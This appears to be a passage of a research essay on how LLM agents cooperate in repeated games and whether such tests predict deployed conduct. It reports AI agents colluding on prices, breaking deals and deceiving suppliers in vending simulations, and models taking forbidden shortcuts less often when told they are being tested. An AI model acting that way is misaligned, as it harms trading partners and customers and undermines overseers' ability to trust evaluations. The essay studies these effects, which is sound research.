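Reports of experiments should give both the rule that ended the games and the wording shown to the agents. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to withdraw a comparison because their first paper described the wrong rule. In *Coopshift*, the stated 99% chance of continuing was false, because every game ran for exactly 200 rounds. With a real 99% chance, only about one game in seven would last that long. The agents could not have known during a game that its length was fixed, and equal lengths make the records easier to compare.

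### How many games it takes

Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two cooperation rates, p₁ and p₂, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of games needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a last-round cooperation rate of 50% from one of 60% requires 385 games in each group, and distinguishing 80% from 90% requires about 200. Each game provides only one last-round choice, which counts only if both players cooperated in the round before. If 60% of games meet this condition, about 640 games must be played in each group to get 385 usable ones. With 30 games in each condition, as Madmoun and Lahlou used, an experiment would probably miss any difference in last-round choices smaller than about 35 percentage points.

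In the crossed design, each game can count toward several comparisons. Four of the 12 conditions have a known horizon and four have a hidden one, so comparing the two takes about 97 usable games per condition, or roughly 1,160 across all 12. Detecting a 10-point difference in the effect of disclosure between short and long memories takes four times as many, about 4,600.

Paired prompts need far fewer answers than unpaired ones. Suppose the ending changes the agent's answer in 20% of pairs, with the agent cooperating only when more rounds will follow in 15% of all pairs and only in the final round in 5%. About 155 pairs, or 310 answers, would then be enough to detect the 10-point difference.

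These figures assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent tests of the model. If ten pairs share each history and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the experiment needs 3.7 times as many pairs, or about 570. Adding histories and phrasings is usually better than collecting more answers to each one.

### When longer episodes help agents do the task

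Episode length can change a cooperation score even when agents have nothing to gain from defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut had ten copies of a language model work on tasks that each required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Agents neither gained nor lost anything by sending a piece. In the prompt, the researchers told every agent to maximize the group's revenue and gave the current round and the total number of rounds. The main experiment lasted 20 rounds, and they repeated it with 10 and 30.

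| Model | Tasks in 10 rounds | In 20 rounds | In 30 rounds | 30 rounds ÷ 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 80.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6 | 161.0 | 261.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0 | 132.0 | 190.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 215.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 75.2 | 122.6 | 1.9 |
| Program that plays perfectly | 100.0 | 204.0 | 314.0 | 3.1 |

Of the eight models, only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than three times as many tasks in 30 rounds as in 10. Even the perfect program slightly more than tripled its output, because agents keep the information they receive and so have less to ask for later.

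A slow start would produce this pattern. If a group wastes its first four rounds, it works for 60% of a ten-round episode and 87% of a 30-round one. An agent that defects in the last four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma has the same two cooperation rates. The averages don't distinguish these cases, but the output in each round would. Yadav and colleagues think the extra rounds let o3 recover from early confusion, and its messages per completed task did fall from 44 to 19.

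Automating half of the exchange in 20-round episodes separated willingness from skill. When the automated system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the perfect score, so it could do the work. When the system made every request and o3 only had to send information, o3 reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% in that second test, which means it was already sharing nearly everything. Its gains in longer episodes therefore probably came from doing the task better. o3's gains could reflect either better coordination or more sharing, and repeating the automated tests at 10 and 30 rounds would distinguish between these explanations.

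The figures are also noisy because each comes from five runs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76% of the perfect score in 10 rounds, 41% in 20 and 68% in 30, and a simple effect of length would not explain that pattern.

### How much the rest of the prompt matters

Prompt details unrelated to the ending can change cooperation far more than one last-round defection does. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested such details in prisoner's dilemmas with ten announced rounds and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told each model to act as a strategic player who maximizes its long-term payoff, and wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They also varied how the prompt described the game and laid out the history.

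The table gives figures from the follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Each figure is the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
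|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the player description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Defecting in the last of ten rounds lowers an agent's average cooperation rate by 10 percentage points. In three of the four models, changing the format of the player description had a larger effect than this. Changing the layout of the history had a much smaller effect, but that comparison didn't vary how many past rounds the prompt showed.

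The three descriptions also differed slightly in wording. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph, 23% with the list and 97% with the table. The list and the table contain nearly the same phrases, so the layout must have caused most of the difference between those two. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about 36 percentage points less with either the list or the table than with the paragraph, so the wording could have caused that drop.

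The choice of partner changed the result again. With a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round when the description was a table than when it was a paragraph. That is the largest difference possible, so the model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. Yet when two copies of the model played each other with the table, they cooperated almost all the time. This gap between the two tests was present in round one, before either player had moved, so the prompts probably differed in some other way too.

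Ye and colleagues also count an answer as a defection if it is still unreadable after one retry. Part of a format's effect could therefore come from unreadable answers, which caused most of the recorded decline in cooperation in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games.

Every game in these audits had a known length, so the audits do not show whether the endgame effect depends on the format. Paired prompts can test this, because both prompts in a pair use the same format and differ only in the ending. If the effect is 60 points with a paragraph and 5 with a list, neither figure describes the model in general. The two cooperation rates behind each figure also matter, since the rate can't fall much at the end if a model already defects in most rounds.

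## From tests to open-ended deployment

Real dealings may end on a fixed date when a contract runs out, without warning when a customer closes a chat session, or when a developer retires the model version that one side has been using. Many have no foreseeable end.

### Matching real endings to tests

The table pairs each kind of ending with the test that resembles it most.

| How the dealing ends | Example | Closest test | Reason |
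|---|---|---|---|
| On a date both sides know | A contract for 12 monthly deliveries, with no renewal | Known horizon | Both sides can identify the last delivery and plan for it |
| When one side leaves | A customer can close a chat session after any reply | Random termination | The agent can't tell which exchange is the last, but past sessions may give it the odds |
| On a date that somebody else has set | A developer retires the model version, and the prompt doesn't mention the date | Hidden horizon | A last exchange exists, but the agent doesn't know when it will come |
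| With no end in view | An agent reorders stock from the same supplier every week | Random termination with δ close to 1 | Another order is always likely, and there is no final number to guess |
| After one exchange | An agent buys once from a stranger, and neither side leaves a review | One-shot play | No later round exists, and no record reaches later partners |

The details of a contract can change which test it resembles. If both sides expect to renew, the twelfth delivery is only the last round of one game in a series, like the final loan payment for the borrowers in Sierra Leone.

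Retirement is harder to classify as an ending because its effect depends on whether the agent has a successor. If a new version takes over with the same records, little ends, because the partner is still dealing with the same company. If there is no successor and the developer has published the retirement date, the partner may know the date when the agent does not. The partner can then defect in the last exchange at no risk, while the agent cooperates because it expects more exchanges.

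Experiments with random termination usually keep δ, the chance of another round, constant, but in deployment that chance can change. A weekly order with a 1% chance of stopping continues for 100 weeks on average. If the agent then reads that its supplier is in trouble, it might put the chance of each further order at 30%. That is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, which requires a chance of at least 50% with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A test at δ = 0.99 does not show what the agent would do that week. An experimenter could test this by changing the stated odds partway through a game.

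### Games and conduct in people

A well-matched test may still predict little. In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave six reasons why people might behave differently in laboratory games than elsewhere, including the games' artificial time horizons. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared the same people's behavior in both settings. Participants played seven games about sharing, trusting and contributing to a group. On a later day, as they left the laboratory, they had a chance to give money or help somebody.

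LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one of 40 correlations between behavior in games and behavior outside them was statistically significant, and that none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two significant results before correction. The games were all one-shot, which excluded the effects of learning and reputation, as the working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), explains. The study therefore casts doubt on games as measures of general generosity, but it does not test whether endgame defection carries over outside the games.

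Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also pooled the earlier research and found an average correlation of 0.14, so behavior in a game accounted for about 2% of the variation in behavior outside it. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, asked whether a more realistic game would better predict behavior outside the game. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another, who has no say. A few days later, participants walked past a woman collecting for a charity, and some weeks after that they received an email about volunteering.

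| Version of the game | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Divide €5 with another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Divide €5 with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The same, with money the player has earned | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, with a request made in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

(The figures 0.18 and 0.58 are derived from the increases that the paper reports.) In the last version, an assistant stood outside the laboratory door with a donation box and used almost the same words as the collector in the square. The game now closely resembled the donation request, and it predicted donations well. It did not predict interest in volunteering, which had a correlation of only 0.02 with donating.

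Most of the increase in the correlation came from having people earn the money. Making the recipient a charity, the most obvious way to make the game realistic, did not raise it. A test designer who copies one feature of a real interaction, such as its ending, therefore can't assume that this feature is the one that matters.

### Answers and play within one game

A language model's judgments about the choices in a game can differ from how it plays. In the shared-pool game of *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, each player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and if the group missed its target, a catastrophe destroyed everybody's savings with a stated probability. When the researchers asked about two of the choices in separate prompts, several models ranked them correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed. In the game, the same models contributed the same amount whatever the risk.

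Results from paired prompts call for caution because each prompt takes a single answer from a model instead of letting it play. A model might answer "round 10 of 10" and "round 10 of 20" differently but still play both games the same way. Running some full games under each ending would show whether its answers match how it plays.

### A shared lake with no announced end

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a longer simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a resource. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to each other. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

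Every run stopped after 12 months, but the published prompts contain no end date. Each agent's instruction is to optimize its income "in the long run over many months", so the horizon is hidden. The prompts do include the current date, starting with January 1, so an agent could have guessed that the run would stop in December.

An announced end would change the theoretical prediction. In month 12, fish left in the lake are worth nothing, so each agent tries to catch as much as it can. In month 11, a ton left in the lake becomes two tons, which five agents share. The agent that left it gets back only 0.4 tons, so it does better to catch the ton immediately. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Agents who reasoned this way would empty the lake in month one and earn 20 tons each, compared with 120 tons each for a steady catch over the year.

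Most of the 15 models did almost exactly that, although they had no end to reason back from. Claude 3 Haiku emptied the resource in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues attribute such collapses largely to the models' failure to work out the long-term effects of their catches. An early collapse can therefore come from poor foresight as well as full backward induction. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across three versions of the simulation.

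Survival rates can't show whether the better models changed their conduct in the last month. A group that empties the lake in month one scores one month of survival, so a group that empties it in month 12 scores the full 12. The share of catches above the sustainable level is more informative. In the fishing version, groups of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agents survived the year in all five runs, and only 0.35% and 0.51% of their catches exceeded that level. If all five agents had overfished in the last month of every run, the share would have been at least 5 of the 60 catches in each run, or about 8%, so these agents evidently did not treat month 12 as the end.

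These results also do not show that cooperation in a matrix game predicts good management of a lake. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran, while an earlier Llama of the same size emptied the resource in the first month of every GovSim run. The difference between versions may explain this, but the tasks also differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt labels the two options and lists their payoffs. In the fishery, the model has to work out how much it can safely catch, so even a model disposed to cooperate can ruin the lake by getting that amount wrong.

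Piatti and colleagues tested models on some of the abilities GovSim requires, and found that a model's ability to form beliefs about other agents had a correlation of 0.83 with how long its groups survived. This is the closest thing to a validated prediction in GovSim. But groups of many of the weaker models survived only about one month, so the correlation may mostly reflect a gap between strong and weak models. It is little help in predicting which of two strong models would cooperate more. All of the models are also at least two years old.

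### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. It tests whether an agent can stay coherent through a very long task, and cooperation was not its main subject. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run covers one simulated year and the score is the final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

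This scoring gives an agent a reason to change its behavior if it knows when the year ends. After the last day, neither a supplier's goodwill nor unsold stock is worth anything to it. An agent that stops reordering in the final weeks is managing its stock sensibly, while one that leaves its last invoice unpaid is defecting on a supplier. Both raise the balance, so we can't distinguish them by the score.

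According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model "has one simulated year to make as much money as it can". This does not establish that the agent's instructions included the end date. Until the wording of the prompt is clear, the results can't serve as evidence about the effect of either a known or a hidden end date.

At least one broken agreement had little to do with the ending. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. To learn whether such defections also cluster near the end, researchers would need to count the agreements still in force each month and calculate the share that an agent breaks.

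In later runs, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it had not paid for. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may not explain the end of the collusion, because the other two models also changed and price-fixing requires another agent to agree.

In these runs, it also matters whom an agent cooperates with. Rivals who keep to a minimum price are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. A high cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma could mean that an agent will be loyal to its suppliers or that it will reliably collude with its competitors.

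In matrix games, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models that Affonso tested, at 71.5%. Opus 5, a later model in the same line, broke agreements with rival agents and invented supplier bids in a vending test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The comparison is rough because the version, the partners and the instructions all differed, and the instructions alone might account for the contrast. A vending agent's task is to make money, and in the experiments by Pal and colleagues, one sentence about maximizing points stopped three of five models from cooperating in round one.

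### When a new version takes over

A test result applies to one version of a model, and the next version can behave very differently. The table shows average cooperation rates from Affonso.

| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | None | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

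Affonso emphasizes the fall in cooperation from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Part of that gap may come from size, because Nano models are smaller than Mini models and cooperated less within the same generation. GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated 48.4% of the time. But cooperation still fell by 44 percentage points within the Mini line, and it rose by about as much in Google's models. A customer therefore could not have guessed whether a newer model would cooperate more or less than an older one.

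The paper overstates the effect of upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini when it warns that a company would get a model that defects 33 times as often. Defection rises from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. The figure of 33 is GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by GPT-5 Nano's. Even so, upgrading during an ongoing interaction could do lasting damage, because a partner that plays grim trigger would stop cooperating for good after the new model's first defection.

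Affonso announced the length of every game, so some of these shifts could reflect a change in how models respond to a known ending. Running each version under random termination as well would show whether its cooperation has changed in general or only when the ending is announced.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that results did not rise or fall steadily from version to version, and they recommend repeated testing. Two of the seven models in their study are already retired. Anyone who relies on such a test needs to rerun it before switching versions, using the same prompts and settings so that the results are comparable.

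### When a model suspects a test

Frontier models often consider that they might be in a test, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute. This suspicion makes tests less predictive of behavior in deployment only if it changes what a model does, and in some cases it seems to. In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and the experiment measured cheating on a task rather than defection against a partner.

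A repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is easy to recognize as an experiment. A model that recognizes it might cooperate more because it expects to be judged. It might also expect the game to end soon, as experiments do, and cooperate less because a partner's trust would then be less valuable. These effects could cancel out, so an unchanged cooperation rate would not prove that recognizing the experiment had no effect.

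Researchers could add a line like peralice's to half of the games in each ending condition. If the line raises cooperation equally under known and random endings, the model is probably responding to the prospect of being judged. If it changes cooperation mainly when the game's length is hidden, the model may be revising its guess about that length.

### Random termination as the default

Random termination is the better default for interactions with no fixed end, because there is no known last round and, unlike with a hidden horizon, the agent knows the probability δ that another round will follow. Testing several values of δ also shows whether cooperation depends on the value of future rounds.

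The main objection is that an agent in a real dealing may infer that the end has come. With the standard payoffs, though, mere suspicion should seldom be enough to justify defection. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, and the agent thinks that the present round is the last with probability q. If it is not the last, 1/(1 − δ) more rounds follow on average. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when the expected number of later rounds is at least one, which here means

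(1 − q)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or q ≤ δ.

At δ = 0.99, the agent would gain from defecting only if it were more than 99% sure that the round was the last. At δ = 0.9, the threshold would be 90%.

Some deployed agents will be sure which interaction is their last. A contract specifies its last delivery, and a company that is changing suppliers may announce its final order. A model that reacts to the wording of a message without calculating might also defect on a much weaker hint that the end is near. Tests that end at random would not reveal this behavior in an agent like Gemini 3 Pro, which defected in every final round that Affonso announced.

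The importance of this omission depends on the stakes at the end. In an interaction of 100 equal rounds, a partner that cooperates throughout loses 3 of its 300 points to a single last-round defection. If the last round is a final invoice with 20 times the usual stakes, the partner loses 60 of 357 points, or 17%. Tests of an agent that will handle large final payments should therefore include known endings too. If the agent will work only on fixed-term contracts, the results from those tests should come first.

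A mixed design would be closer to many real cases. The experimenter could state a 1% chance of stopping after each round, let the agents play 20 rounds, and then announce that the next round will be the last. Telling only one agent would reproduce the case where a partner knows that a model will be retired and the model does not. Neither version has a direct counterpart among the standard tests, which fix the players' information at the start.

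### What a direct validation would need

Nobody appears to have tested the same model versions in both matrix games and long dealings to check whether last-round cooperation in the games predicts conduct near the end of the dealings. GovSim would be a practical place to start. Researchers could run it with the 12-month limit announced, with the limit hidden, and with a stated chance of stopping each month, then compare each model's catches in the last month with its behavior under the matching ending in the prisoner's dilemma.

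The number of models needed depends on how strong the link is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = (2.8/z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

Detecting a correlation of 0.65, the best that Wang and Navarro-Martinez achieved, would take about 16 models. Detecting one of 0.14, the average in the earlier human research, would take nearly 400, far more than any of these studies tested. Models from one developer also tend to behave alike. The four frontier Claude models that Affonso tested were within 2.5 percentage points of each other, so they provide much less information than four unrelated models would.

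Success in a simulation would still need to be tested in real dealings. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. A single shop can reveal conduct that no game includes, but one agent in one month gives almost no basis for a correlation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI agents start real businesses and compete for profit, which could eventually supply many more cases, but so far there have been few dealings. One of its businesses, Santa Picked Up, had lost $177 and made four sales, which leaves hardly any repeat customers whose first and last purchases could be compared.
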